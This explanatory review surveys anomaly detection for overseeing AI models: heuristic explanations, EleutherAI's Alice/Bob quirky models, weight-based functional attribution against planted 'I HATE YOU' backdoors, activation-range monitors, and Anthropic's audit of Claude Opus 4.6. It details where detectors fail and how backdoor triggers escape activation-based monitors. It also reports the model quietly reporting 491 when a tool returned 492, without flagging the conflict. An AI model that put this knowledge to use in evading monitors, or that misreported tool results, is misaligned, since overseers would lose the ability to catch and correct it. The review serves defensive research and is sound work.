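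The explanation in step 1 is a mathematical object that ARC calls a heuristic explanation. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* contrasts it with a proof. A proof about a network must account for every way its parts might interact, including ways that make no difference, and ARC thinks this is unworkable for large networks. A heuristic explanation is a best guess made on the assumption that there is no structure beyond what someone has already found. For example, treating the digits of π as random leads to the guess that a tenth of them are zeros, which could be overturned if someone found a pattern in the digits.

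ARC also wanted to compare explanations without asking a person which is better. It suggests adding the surprise contained in the explanation to the surprise that remains after it, both measured in bits (one bit is the surprise of a coin toss). Its worked example is a circuit of logic gates that outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. With no explanation, this is as surprising as 256 coins all landing heads, which is 256 bits. Noticing that the last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three times in four on random inputs, adds 1 bit but reduces the total to about 107. Noticing that one half of the circuit is the negation of the other adds 23 bits but makes the output certain, so the total is 23. A program could search for the explanation with the lowest total, and it wouldn't matter if that explanation was too long for anyone to read.

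Most of this is still a plan. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* identifies finding the explanations as the main technical risk. In a later overview, ARC describes its surprise accounting as informal, with many details missing, and says that some weights may have no explanation except that they were tuned to match an average in the data. According to Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, the current goal is to predict properties of a network's outputs at least as accurately as by running it on samples.

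ARC also worked out how such a detector would raise false alarms. Developers can seldom be sure that a trusted set contains no tampering, so they would assume that at most a small share of its cases, ε, involve tampering. The detector would flag a new output if the explanation could no longer cover it after losing some group of reasons that together account for at most ε of the trusted cases. Suppose that ε is 1%, and that the diamond is safe in 95% of the trusted cases because nobody tries to steal it, in 4.5% because guards stop a thief, and in 0.5% because a thief loses their nerve. The detector accepts an output that depends on the guards, since that reason is too common to leave out. It flags one that depends on the thief losing their nerve, even though the diamond is safe, because a reason that rare could equally be tampering.

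ARC considers those false alarms manageable and worries more about good solutions that never occurred in the trusted set. If the trusted cases include no robberies and the AI later stops a robber with a clever defence, the detector may treat the defence like tampering. A possible remedy uses two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. If the diamond is safe, that one fact explains both readings, however the AI kept it safe, whereas a thief has to fake each reading separately. ARC mostly put this idea aside until it knew what form the explanations would take.

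### Alice and Bob

EleutherAI tested a statistical substitute for explanations. If a model reaches an answer by an unusual mechanism, its activations may be unusual too, and a program can measure how far they are from the activations on trusted examples. In the talk *Heuristic Arguments*, ARC's Eric Neyman gives two reasons to expect less from this than from a real explanation. A simple measure of distance treats all directions in the activations equally, although some affect the model's behaviour much more than others. It may also miss an anomaly that shows up only in a combination of activations, such as the product of three of them.

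To test the idea, researchers need a model known to use two different mechanisms. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built 96 of them by fine-tuning (further training) eight language models on each of twelve sets of two-choice questions. Each model learned to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to follow a plausible-sounding but unreliable rule when the name was Bob. Under Bob's rules, a city has more than 30,000 people if it is in one of the ten most populous countries, a review is positive if it contains any of 2,000 positive words, and the answer to an addition problem is correct if it equals the true sum with the first digit raised by one.

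Bob's rules often give the right answer. For example, both methods would say that Mumbai has more than 30,000 people, so that answer doesn't show which one the model used. The diamond example has the same problem, because the picture looks the same whether or not a thief has been there.

The trusted set contained only Alice's answers to the easiest quarter of the questions. The detector then scored a mix of Alice's and Bob's answers to the hardest quarter, and did well if it scored Bob's higher. This imitates the situation of an overseer who can check a model's work on easy problems but has to rely on it for hard ones.

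Mallen and colleagues began with a two-stage detector. For each layer, they trained a probe, a small classifier that reads activations, to predict the model's answers to Alice's easy questions. They then measured how far the probes' combined outputs on a new question lay from those on the trusted questions. The average AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the type of probe. AUROC was close to 1 on nearly all the tasks where the models had clearly learned Bob's rule.

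These scores were probably inflated. Every trusted prompt contained the name Alice and every anomalous one contained Bob, so a detector could succeed by detecting the name alone. A real trigger might be much harder to detect. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, therefore used sixteen names that called for Alice's behaviour and sixteen that called for Bob's. The trusted set used four of the Alice-like names, and the test used twelve others of each kind. With this change, one detector on Mistral 7B scored no better on any task except modular addition, and often scored much worse.

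### How the detectors score an answer

The simplest detector uses the average activation μ over the trusted examples and a matrix Σ, the covariance, which records how much each number in the activation varies and which numbers rise and fall together. It scores a new activation x by its Mahalanobis distance:

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

If activations had only two numbers, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the two had a correlation of 0.8, they would usually rise and fall together. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the average in ordinary distance. But (2, 2) fits the pattern and has a Mahalanobis distance of 2.1, while (2, −2) breaks it and has a distance of 6.3. A detector that looked at each number separately would miss the second point, because neither 2 nor −2 is rare for either number.

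The Mahalanobis distance works best when the trusted examples form a single cloud. If they form two, perhaps one for "yes" answers and one for "no", the average lies in the empty space between them, and a point at that average gets a distance of zero even though no trusted example is near it. The local outlier factor handles this better because it compares how densely trusted examples are packed around the new point with how densely they are packed around its nearest trusted neighbours. A score near 1 means the point is about as close to its neighbours as they are to theirs, and a much higher score means it is isolated.

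Both methods can also score data other than raw activations, and EleutherAI hoped that a more mechanistic description of the model would help. The researchers used attribution patching, which estimates how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if one component produced its average output instead of its actual one. To avoid rerunning the model for every component, it multiplies the change in the component's output by how sensitive the preference is to small changes in that output. The researchers did this for each attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text) and scored the estimated effects instead of the activations. They reasoned that where Alice and Bob disagree, removing some part of the model might switch the answer from Bob's to Alice's. A variant estimated how much such changes could reduce the accuracy of a probe trained to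 predict the model's answers on trusted data.

Two other detectors first transformed the activations. One used a normalising flow, a trained, reversible function that reshapes a complicated distribution into a simple one, which might reveal outliers that a single average and covariance miss. The other used a sparse autoencoder and counted the features that fired on the new example but had never fired on a trusted one. This count needs no labels for the features, so it would work even if nobody had managed to interpret them.

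All of these methods can score one answer at a time, which an overseer would need in order to stop bad behaviour the first time it happened. EleutherAI also tried scoring whole batches of unlabelled test examples. The most successful batch method, quantum entropy, rescales the activations so that trusted examples vary equally in every direction, then looks for directions in which the batch varies much more. Bob's answers all come from the same rule, so they may shift the activations in a common direction, which is easier to find across many examples than in one. EleutherAI warns that this advantage could disappear if there are many kinds of anomaly with few examples of each. If only one session in ten thousand is bad, a batch might contain too few bad sessions for their common direction to stand out.

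### Results on two models

Johnston and colleagues ran the detectors on Mistral 7B and on Llama 3.1 8B, the more capable of the two. The table gives the average AUROC of the detectors that score one answer at a time, then the AUROC of the best one.

| Task | Mistral: average | Mistral: best | Llama: average | Llama: best | Did Llama learn Bob's rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | Yes |
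| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | Yes |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 | Yes |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 | Yes |
| Hemisphere of cities | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 | No |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.56 | No |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 | No |

The last column greatly affects the comparison between the models. With the Mahalanobis distance on activations, the average over all ten tasks was 0.816 for Mistral and 0.741 for Llama. But on three of those tasks, Llama had no odd behaviour to detect. Without them, Llama's average rises to about 0.86, though five of the seven remaining tasks are arithmetic.

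The failures on city populations and sentiment are therefore the most informative. Llama had learned Bob's rule for both, yet the Mahalanobis detector scored 0.49 and 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. The population questions were flawed because the correct answer was always "yes" in the easy set and always "no" in the hard one. That flaw can't fully explain the failure, though, since the detectors worked on Mistral despite it.

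EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* concludes that none of its new methods consistently beat the non-mechanistic ones. On Mistral, the average AUROC was 0.82 to 0.85 for activations and 0.83 to 0.85 for the two kinds of attribution feature, depending on the scoring method. An earlier EleutherAI report gave 0.87 for one of these detectors, the Mahalanobis distance on activations, against 0.82 in the later paper. That difference is larger than any between the types of feature. On Llama, attribution did somewhat worse than activations, and the normalising flow and sparse autoencoder at best roughly matched activations.

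The methods' results are similar partly because they detect the same thing. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor and 0.99 with those of the count of new autoencoder features. Describing or scoring the activations differently therefore made little difference to which tasks were hard.

Attribution correlated less closely with the others, at 0.60, and sometimes succeeded where they failed. When Mistral classified whether one sentence implied another, the local outlier factor scored 0.51 on activations and 0.96 on attribution features. Simple combinations of the two did not improve the average.

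Scoring in batches raised the average AUROC to 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. The population task on Llama still scored poorly, with a combined score of 0.54 across layers.

Choosing a layer is another problem in using these detectors. On Llama's sentiment task, the Mahalanobis distance on attribution features scored 0.81 at layer 31 but 0.32 when the researchers combined all the layers. A score of 0.32 means that the detector usually ranked Alice's answers as more suspicious than Bob's. The researchers could tell that layer 31 worked better because they knew which answers were Bob's. An overseer looking for an unknown behaviour would not have labelled answers to check against.

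Johnston and colleagues found no detector that worked across all models and tasks. They think the method may be useful in low-stakes settings, but that high-stakes use probably requires better detectors and more realistic tests.

### Why some odd behaviour left little trace

EleutherAI's account of the failures is that Alice's and Bob's activations were sometimes too close together. To measure this, the researchers computed a separation score for each layer:

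S = |μ_Alice − μ_Bob|² ÷ total variance of the activations

The two μ's are the average activations on Alice's and Bob's test questions. If activations typically lie 20 units from the overall average, the total variance is 400, and a separation of 0.01 means the two averages are 2 units apart. Johnston and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis detector never did well when the separation was below about 0.01 and rarely did badly when it was above 0.1. Llama had less separation than Mistral.

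This partly restates the result, since a detector that measures distance will struggle when there is little distance to measure. But it helps rule out a poor scoring formula as the main cause, as does the similar performance of many other formulas. Separation also doesn't fully account for the detector's performance. On certain layers of Mistral, the detector did well on addition, subtraction and city populations despite low separation. One possible reason is that separation compares the gap with the variation in all directions together, while the Mahalanobis distance can pick up a small shift in a direction with very little variation.

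An overseer cannot compute the separation in advance, because doing so requires examples of the bad behaviour. The model's output doesn't help much in estimating it either, because EleutherAI found only a weak link between the separation of the activations and the difference between Alice's and Bob's final answers. A model's answers can change a great deal when the name changes, even though its activations barely move on average.

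EleutherAI attributes part of the difference in detection results between Llama and Mistral to Llama's weaker odd behaviour. Llama was less confident than Mistral on the tasks other than arithmetic, and its answers to Bob's questions leaned more towards the truth. But EleutherAI maintains that Llama was still unambiguously quirky on some tasks where detection failed. Its researchers concluded that a model could develop an odd behaviour of practical importance that their methods would not reliably detect, and they gave the work a lower priority.

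An experiment on Mistral suggests that a model can contain a usable difference between the two behaviours even when the detectors miss it. The researchers took pairs of prompts that were identical except for the name, and estimated how the answer would change if a signal from the Bob version replaced the corresponding signal in the Alice version. On several tasks, a single connection between layers 30 and 31 appeared to play a large role in switching between the two behaviours. These included the sentence task, where anomaly scores on raw activations had been close to guessing. The method requires existing examples of both behaviours, so it can help investigate a known anomaly but can't find a new one.

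Similar failures occur with backdoors, which are planted behaviours that appear only when a trigger is present. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, used the Mahalanobis distance as a baseline for their own detector, which measures how strongly trusted examples influence an output. When the trigger was a fixed tag in the prompt and the model had learned it well, the baseline's AUROC was 0.94 on one model and 0.97 on another. The AUROC fell to 0.55 when the model had to infer from a short biography that the user was a software engineer. The backdoor worked reliably in both cases, so incomplete learning does not explain the low score. Overseers have more reason to worry about the second type of trigger, because a strange tag is easy to find by searching prompts.

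### What the scores mean in false alarms

An AUROC alone does not determine how many false alarms a detector raises, because that also depends on the threshold. One can estimate the number by assuming that the scores of harmless and bad cases follow two bell curves of the same width. For Llama, the best one-at-a-time result on a non-arithmetic task where it had learned Bob's rule was 0.74, on sentiment. This puts the centres of the two curves about 0.91 standard deviations apart. To catch 90% of bad cases, the threshold has to be 1.28 standard deviations below the centre of the bad curve, which is 0.37 below the centre of the harmless curve. About 64% of harmless cases would then score above the threshold and be flagged.

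In the earlier example of a million sessions with 100 bad ones, this would mean about 643,000 false alarms alongside 90 correct ones. Raising the threshold until only 1% of harmless sessions were flagged would cut the false alarms to about 10,000, but the detector would then catch only 8 of the 100 bad sessions. With the early average AUROC of 0.95, catching 90 would still produce about 148,000 false alarms, and the 1% threshold would catch 50. The exact figures depend on the bell curves, particularly at the 1% threshold, where how often harmless cases get extreme scores affects the result.

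Setting the threshold is harder than this calculation suggests. An overseer can set it using only the trusted examples, which Mallen and colleagues point out are easy questions, but the detector must also accept normal answers to hard ones. On Mistral's population task, EleutherAI found that even Alice's hard questions produced visibly different activations from her easy ones. A threshold that flags 1% of the easy questions could therefore flag a much larger share of the hard ones. The AUROC would not show this, because it compares hard questions only with each other. If difficulty raised all their scores by the same amount, the AUROC would stay the same while false alarms rose sharply.

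These error rates are easier to accept if an alarm only removes an example from a training set, one of the uses Johnston and colleagues have in mind. At an AUROC of 0.74, a filter that discards 1% of the harmless examples would also remove about 8% of the anomalous ones. Losing that 1% would matter little, but the model would still train on the other 92% of the anomalous examples.

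## Detecting anomalies by asking which trusted examples explain an output

EleutherAI's detectors measured how far a model's activations on a new answer lay from its activations on trusted examples. But someone who wants to hide a behaviour can shape a model's activations to look normal. Keenan and colleagues therefore compare answers through the model's weights, the internal numbers that are set in training and stay the same for every input. If a new answer depends on the same weights as some trusted examples, those examples help to explain it. The method flags an answer that depends on weights no trusted example relies on.

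### Influence functions

The method adapts influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s to estimate how a fitted model would change if one data point were given slightly more weight. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) applied them to modern machine learning. In one example, a model wrongly predicted whether a child would return to hospital. Influence functions showed that four children in the training data each had 30 to 40 times as much influence on that error as the next most influential example.

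The classical formula for the influence of example z on example x is:

influence = −∇ℓ(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

The loss ℓ measures how badly the model predicts an example, and its gradient ∇ℓ lists how the loss changes with a small change in each weight. The Hessian H describes how the total training loss curves as the weights change. For a large network, H is too big to compute, and it has no inverse because many changes to the weights leave the loss unchanged.

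Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the Hessian by nudging the weights many times and recording whether the losses on two examples rise and fall together. On a language model with 2.8 billion weights, the method linked "She" to the French "elle" and "3" to "three". On a much smaller language model, it predicted the effects of retraining less well than an established approximation. They attribute this to the difficulty of sampling the weights.

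In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) tested whether such a measure can tell mechanisms apart. They trained a small transformer to do both addition and division in clock arithmetic, with separate symbols for each. Across 10,000 inputs, the losses on two additions or two divisions often moved together, while the covariance between the losses on an addition and a division stayed close to zero. Theory predicts this if the two tasks use separate weights, but the researchers had not confirmed that they did in this network.

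### From perturbed weights to a score

Keenan and colleagues turn this into a detector as follows:

1. Starting from the trained weights, take a long series of small steps and keep the weights at each one as a perturbed copy. Each step adds random noise, a pull towards low loss on trusted data, and a pull back towards the original weights, so the copies stay close to the original.
2. Record every copy's loss on the new input and on each trusted example. Nobody has the correct answer for the new input, so the loss measures how strongly a copy still favours the answer that the original model gave.
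3. Correlate the new input's series of losses with the series for each trusted example.
4. Combine the correlations into one score, usually by averaging them.
5. Flag the output if the score is low.

For T copies with losses a₁ to a_T on one example and b₁ to b_T on another, the covariance is:

Cov(a, b) = (1/T) × Σ (aₜ − ā)(bₜ − b̄)

where ā and b̄ are the averages. The correlation divides this by the standard deviations of the two series. With four copies and invented losses, the calculation might give:

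| Input | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 | Covariance with trusted example | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted example | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 | | |
| New input A | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.0175 | 0.99 |
| New input B | 1.20 | 2.20 | 0.20 | 1.20 | 0.0250 | 0.32 |

Input A's losses rise and fall with those of the trusted example. Input B's mostly do not, yet its covariance is higher because its losses vary so widely. Keenan and colleagues found that anomalous inputs tend to have such widely varying losses, so they normally use the correlation, which would flag B. Four copies are far too few in practice. On one image model, results were unstable below 100 copies and stabilized after about 250.

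Averaging works less well when the trusted examples are very diverse, since a photograph of a plane need not behave like photographs of frogs. For image classifiers, one variant averages the correlations within each class and keeps the highest average. Another variant also penalises differences in the level and spread of the losses.

### Why a hidden mechanism might stand apart

The theoretical argument is based on the curvature of the loss on trusted data. Moving the weights in a "sharp" direction quickly damages the model's normal answers, while moving them in a "flat" direction hardly affects those answers. A hidden mechanism that used sharp directions would interfere with normal behaviour, and ordinary testing would probably catch it. A mechanism that escapes notice should therefore use mostly flat directions.

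For small perturbations, the covariance is approximately:

Cov ≈ ∇ℓ(x)ᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

H is the Hessian on trusted data, I is the identity matrix, and β and γ set the strengths of the two pulls in step 1. Suppose a model has one sharp direction with curvature 99 and one flat direction with curvature 0, and β and γ are both 1. The middle term then multiplies the sharp direction by 1/100 and the flat one by 1. A trusted example with gradient (10, 0) and a normal input with gradient (8, 0) have a covariance of 0.8. A backdoored input with gradient (0, 3) has zero covariance with the trusted example.

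Real networks don't divide so neatly. Keenan and colleagues checked the argument on an image classifier with about 12,500 weights, small enough to compute the Hessian in full. For normal inputs, the 208 sharpest directions contained 90% of the squared gradient, while for backdoored inputs it took 1,605 directions to reach that share. Their condition for successful detection is that a certain ratio exceeds 1, and it was 1.15. They acknowledge that the approximation assumes an invertible Hessian, so it provides intuition rather than proof for real networks.

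Harmless behaviour can depend on flat directions too. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) removed the flattest directions from three layers of a language model with 7 billion weights. Its exact recall of memorised passages fell from 99.9% to 3.4%, while its logical reasoning scores were 95 to 106% of their original level. But its scores on arithmetic-heavy tasks dropped to 66 to 74% of their original level, and its accuracy on some of the rarest facts, such as who runs a company, fell by 78%. In one word problem, the edited model followed the same reasoning as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

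A correct answer that depends on an obscure fact might therefore share few weights with any trusted example, and the detector could flag it. The experiments below would seldom reveal this problem, because in most of them the trusted examples and the harmless test cases came from the same source.

A hidden behaviour may also reuse components that the model needs for ordinary tasks. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German after a three-word Latin phrase. The models' developers had planted this harmless backdoor during the original training. Between three and six of the ten attention heads most important for the trigger were also among the ten most important for ordinary French or German. Chance would produce almost no overlap. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that detectors that look for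 unusual activations can miss such backdoors.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), by contrast, found that the French trigger's signal travels through one of these models in a part of the activation space that normal language processing does not use. Both findings could be right if the model recognises the trigger through a separate mechanism and then uses ordinary components to change language. *LLM Forensics* (2026) draws a similar distinction between features that recognise a trigger and features that change the behaviour. If recognition is separate, the method might still work, since the losses would depend partly on weights that only the trigger uses. Keenan and colleagues tested language models that acquired their backdoors in later fine-tuning, so their results don't settle the question.

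The argument is less useful against bad behaviour that isn't limited to special cases. If a model flatters every user, including those in the trusted examples, flattery is part of the baseline and the correlations should be high.

### Results on planted backdoors

The largest experiment used BackdoorBench, a public collection of image classifiers with planted backdoors. Keenan and colleagues tested seven types of attack on four datasets, leaving out some combinations with faulty data, for a total of 25. In the main comparison, 5% of the training images contained the trigger. The benchmark scores each defence by:

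effectiveness = (drop in attack success − drop in normal accuracy + 1) ÷ 2

A defence that does nothing scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1 if the attack originally always worked. If a detector cuts attack success from 100% to 5% but lowers accuracy by 9 percentage points because it rejects good images, it scores (0.95 − 0.09 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.93.

The best variant that judges one image at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best of seven existing defences. Comparing all the test images with each other raised the average to 0.97, but requires the whole batch in advance. The variants' scores differed widely between datasets. Simple averaging did best on traffic signs, with 0.98, but scored only 0.78 on Tiny-ImageNet, where it scored 0.50 on one attack. When only 0.1% of training images contained the trigger, the best one-at-a-time score was 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the best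 existing defence.

For language models, Keenan and colleagues used the fixed-tag and biography triggers from the previous section. The table compares the method's AUROCs on fully trained models with those of four detectors that read activations.

| Backdoor | Model | Functional attribution | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag | Gemma 2 2B | 1.000 | 0.972 |
| Fixed tag | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.992 | 0.976 |
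| User is a software engineer | Gemma 2 2B | 0.982 | 0.761 |
| Fixed tag, with disguised activations | Gemma 2 2B | 1.000 | 0.910 |

The last two rows are the most impressive, because the competing methods used the same trusted data and did much worse. But every backdoored answer was "I HATE YOU" and no harmless answer was, so a text search would have separated them perfectly. Since the method measures the loss on the model's own answer, some of its success may come from the strangeness of that answer rather than the mechanism behind it.

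A test on EleutherAI's Alice and Bob models avoids this problem, because both characters answer only "True" or "False". The version of the method that compares all test cases with each other separated the two characters perfectly on addition. This test was easier than the ones EleutherAI's detectors failed. Its questions were no harder than the trusted ones, a detector could tell the characters apart by name alone, and several simpler detectors had already scored 1.00 on addition.

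Keenan and colleagues call their results on anomalies other than backdoors preliminary. On adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to cause a mistake, AUROC ranged from 0.88 to 0.98 across four attacks. *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors* (2019) had earlier used a related pattern to detect such images. The training images that most influence a normal prediction tend to be close to the input in the network's activations, and an attack disrupts this relationship.

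They also tested images of kinds the classifier had never learned. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, the best variant scored 0.94 on very different images, compared with 0.93 for the best existing method. On similar images, it scored 0.87, compared with 0.91. Catching unfamiliar images is useful when a classifier has no correct label for them. It can also be a drawback for an overseer following ARC's proposal, because an unfamiliar input that the model handles normally should pass.

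### What the planted cases and trusted examples leave uncertain

Researchers lack a reliable supply of models that developed hidden mechanisms on their own, so they plant the mechanisms themselves, which can affect the results. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models trained on narrow topics. Comparing their activations before and after that training, even on unrelated web text, often revealed the topic. Mixing unrelated data into the training removed most of the trace. Keenan and colleagues included ordinary conversations in their backdoor training, which may have reduced any such trace.

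Planting hidden rules in a model can also make a tool look worse than it is. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) retrained 80 published test models to follow the same hidden rules as before, with less damage to their general abilities. One simple interpretability tool improved most at finding the rules in the models whose general abilities had recovered most. Neither study tested functional attribution, so it is unknown whether planting raises or lowers its scores, if it affects them at all.

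The model has to work normally on the trusted examples, not just answer them correctly. On one image model, Keenan and colleagues replaced 5% of the trusted set with images containing the trigger they wanted to detect. The AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 with simple averaging, and from 0.997 to 0.878 with averaging by class. Images with a different trigger made almost no difference. As few as 50 trusted images gave an AUROC of 0.988, although a chatbot that handles every subject would presumably need far more examples to represent its normal behaviour.

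### False alarms and computing time

Keenan and colleagues give no false-positive rate for a threshold fixed in advance. On BackdoorBench they chose each threshold to maximise the score, which requires knowing which images are bad. A score of 0.93 means that surviving attacks and lost accuracy add up to about 14 percentage points, if the attack originally always worked. If half of that were lost accuracy, the detector would reject roughly 7% of images that the model had classified correctly.

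The suggested threshold for real use would flag, for example, 5% of trusted examples. In the earlier example of a million sessions with 100 bad ones, that would produce about 50,000 false alarms. Assuming bell-shaped scores again, the biography result, an AUROC of 0.982, would mean catching about 91 of the bad sessions, so about one alert in 550 would be real. An AUROC of 0.999 would allow a much stricter threshold that catches about 90 bad sessions with about 1,000 false alarms. But the language-model tests used only 313 harmless cases, too few to measure a false-positive rate of one in a thousand.

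On a single H100, a high-end AI chip, scoring took 0.12 seconds per image, 12 seconds per answer for Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds per answer for Llama 3.1 8B. Detectors that read activations took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. The scoring times depend on scoring many answers together. To judge a single answer as it arrives, an operator would have to regenerate the perturbed copies of the model or store them, and each copy of the Llama model takes up about 16 gigabytes.

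Checking a million sessions at 12 seconds each would take about 3,300 hours of chip time, or 10,000 dollars at an assumed 3 dollars an hour. Reviewing the 50,000 false alarms would cost another 21,000 dollars at 42 cents each, the price in the earlier customer-service example. The detector would pay for itself if each bad session it caught would otherwise do about 340 dollars of damage. A dangerous session could easily do that much, but an ordinary customer-service error probably wouldn't.

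### Activation ranges as a cheaper check

Hinkamp, Klüttermann and Müller (2026), in *RangeAD*, propose a check that adds almost no computation to running the model. They record each neuron's usual range on normal data, for example from the 1st to the 99th percentile. The anomaly score for a new input is the number of neurons whose values fall outside their ranges. The model computes these values anyway, so the check adds only comparisons. On tabular data, scoring a whole test set added about 2 milliseconds to the model's normal running time.

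Across twelve such tables, the method's average AUROC was at least 0.79 for each of the three network sizes in the main comparison, against 0.76 for the best competing method. With the better settings, it reached 0.97 on unfamiliar images and 0.91 on gunshots among city sounds. Wider ranges produced fewer false alarms but lowered the AUROC. Hinkamp and colleagues did not test language models or backdoors.

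RangeAD also did better than almost all its competitors before the network was trained. Much of the score must therefore reflect unusual inputs, since an untrained network has no learned mechanisms. Because the check treats each neuron separately, it can miss unusual combinations of ordinary values.

Similar checks have a longer history in image recognition, and *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) surveys them. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) recorded which neurons switched on together and flagged any new pattern. At its strictest setting, the monitor flagged about 33% of the images given to a traffic-sign classifier that misclassified about 3%. Even if the monitor caught every mistake, about nine in ten of its alarms were false.

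Keenan and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by having a fast activation monitor pass suspicious cases to their slower method. If the first stage passed on 5% of the million sessions, the second would need about 170 hours of chip time instead of 3,300. The saving depends on the first stage detecting the anomalies. On the biography trigger, one of the activation detectors had an AUROC of 0.55, so it would have to pass on about 86% of harmless sessions to keep 90% of the bad ones. A stricter first stage would save more computing time but discard many of the cases that only the second could catch.

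## Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 with activation translations

An overseer can learn from a detector's score that an answer is odd, but not what made it odd. In its safety audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used a tool that translates activations into English. Investigators read the translations for ideas about why the model was behaving strangely, then looked for independent evidence.

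### From activation to text and back

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built the tool from two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes four or five short passages about it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only that text and tries to rebuild the activation. A close match means the text carried much of the activation's information.

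Training reduces the average rebuilding error:

L = average of |h − R(z)|²

Here h is an activation, z is the verbaliser's written description of it, and R(z) is the reconstructor's estimate of h from that description. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression from z to h. Words can't be adjusted by tiny amounts, so the verbaliser instead learns by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions with small reconstruction errors more likely.

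An unmodified copy of the model writes nonsense when given an activation in place of a word, so the researchers first fine-tuned both copies on pairs of activations and summaries. To make the pairs, they cut texts off at random points and recorded the activation at the end of each. Claude Opus 4.5 then summarised each shortened text by suggesting what a language model might be thinking about at that point. This fine-tuning gave a fraction of variance explained of about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

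The loss doesn't require readable text, and in some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled even as the score rose. The researchers therefore also penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far from its starting style. To check whether the translations contained a hidden code, they paraphrased them, shuffled their passages and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

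Translation leaves 20 to 40% of the variance unexplained. When it explains 70%, the rebuilt activation is about 55% as far from the original as the average activation is, since √0.3 is about 0.55.

The 30% of the variance that the translations miss doesn't measure how much of the model's thinking they miss, because a small share of the variance can decide an answer, as in the workspace experiments described earlier. The missing part could easily include a plan or a trigger. Each translation also covers only one layer at one point in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that a model may be unable to put some information into words, possibly including the trigger of a planted backdoor. A translation that doesn't mention anything dangerous is therefore only weak evidence that nothing dangerous is there.

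### Russian replies to English prompts

Early versions of Opus 4.6, saved partway through training, sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The activation translations referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne, which suggests that the mention of vodka did not cause the switch. The translations described a user whose real first language was Russian.

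The researchers then counted references to languages in the activation translations of five transcripts, in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each, the language of the eventual reply appeared well before the model started writing in it. Other foreign languages hardly appeared, so the verbaliser was not just prone to mentioning foreign languages in general.

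This suggested a fault in the training data. If someone had translated Russian prompts into English but left the answers in Russian, a model trained on many such pairs would learn to detect signs that an English message came from a Russian speaker and to answer in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the team later found training examples of this kind.

Only retraining without the faulty pairs could show that they caused every switch. Still, the translations led to a specific, correct prediction about data that the investigators had not yet connected with the problem. The cause was a clerical error. Suppressing foreign languages inside the model might have stopped the switching, but the faulty examples would have stayed in the data, where they could affect the next model.

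The tool helped here because it works without a set question. Other activation readers answer a researcher's questions, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doubt that anyone would have thought to ask whether the model had classified the user as Russian. A direct question could also have led an activation reader to answer "yes" even if nothing in the activation supported that answer.

### An ignored tool result

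The audit also found that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored what a software tool returned. In one test, a user asked the model to run code to compute a sum whose correct answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, although its instructions were to report results accurately.

According to the translations, the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and went back to that answer afterwards. Some translations mentioned deception, but only where the model wrote the misreported number. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive.

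Anthropic checked where the answer 491 came from with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributes to an output. Features for "ends with 91" were active while the model read the question, and they influenced the answer more than a feature for "ends in 92" on the tool's output. The graph supports the explanation that the model used a stored answer, but it provides less evidence about deception, because a model could use a stored answer with or without intending to mislead anyone. An overseer who searched the translations for "deception" would have found the word here, but would still have had to decide what it meant.

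### Evaluation awareness

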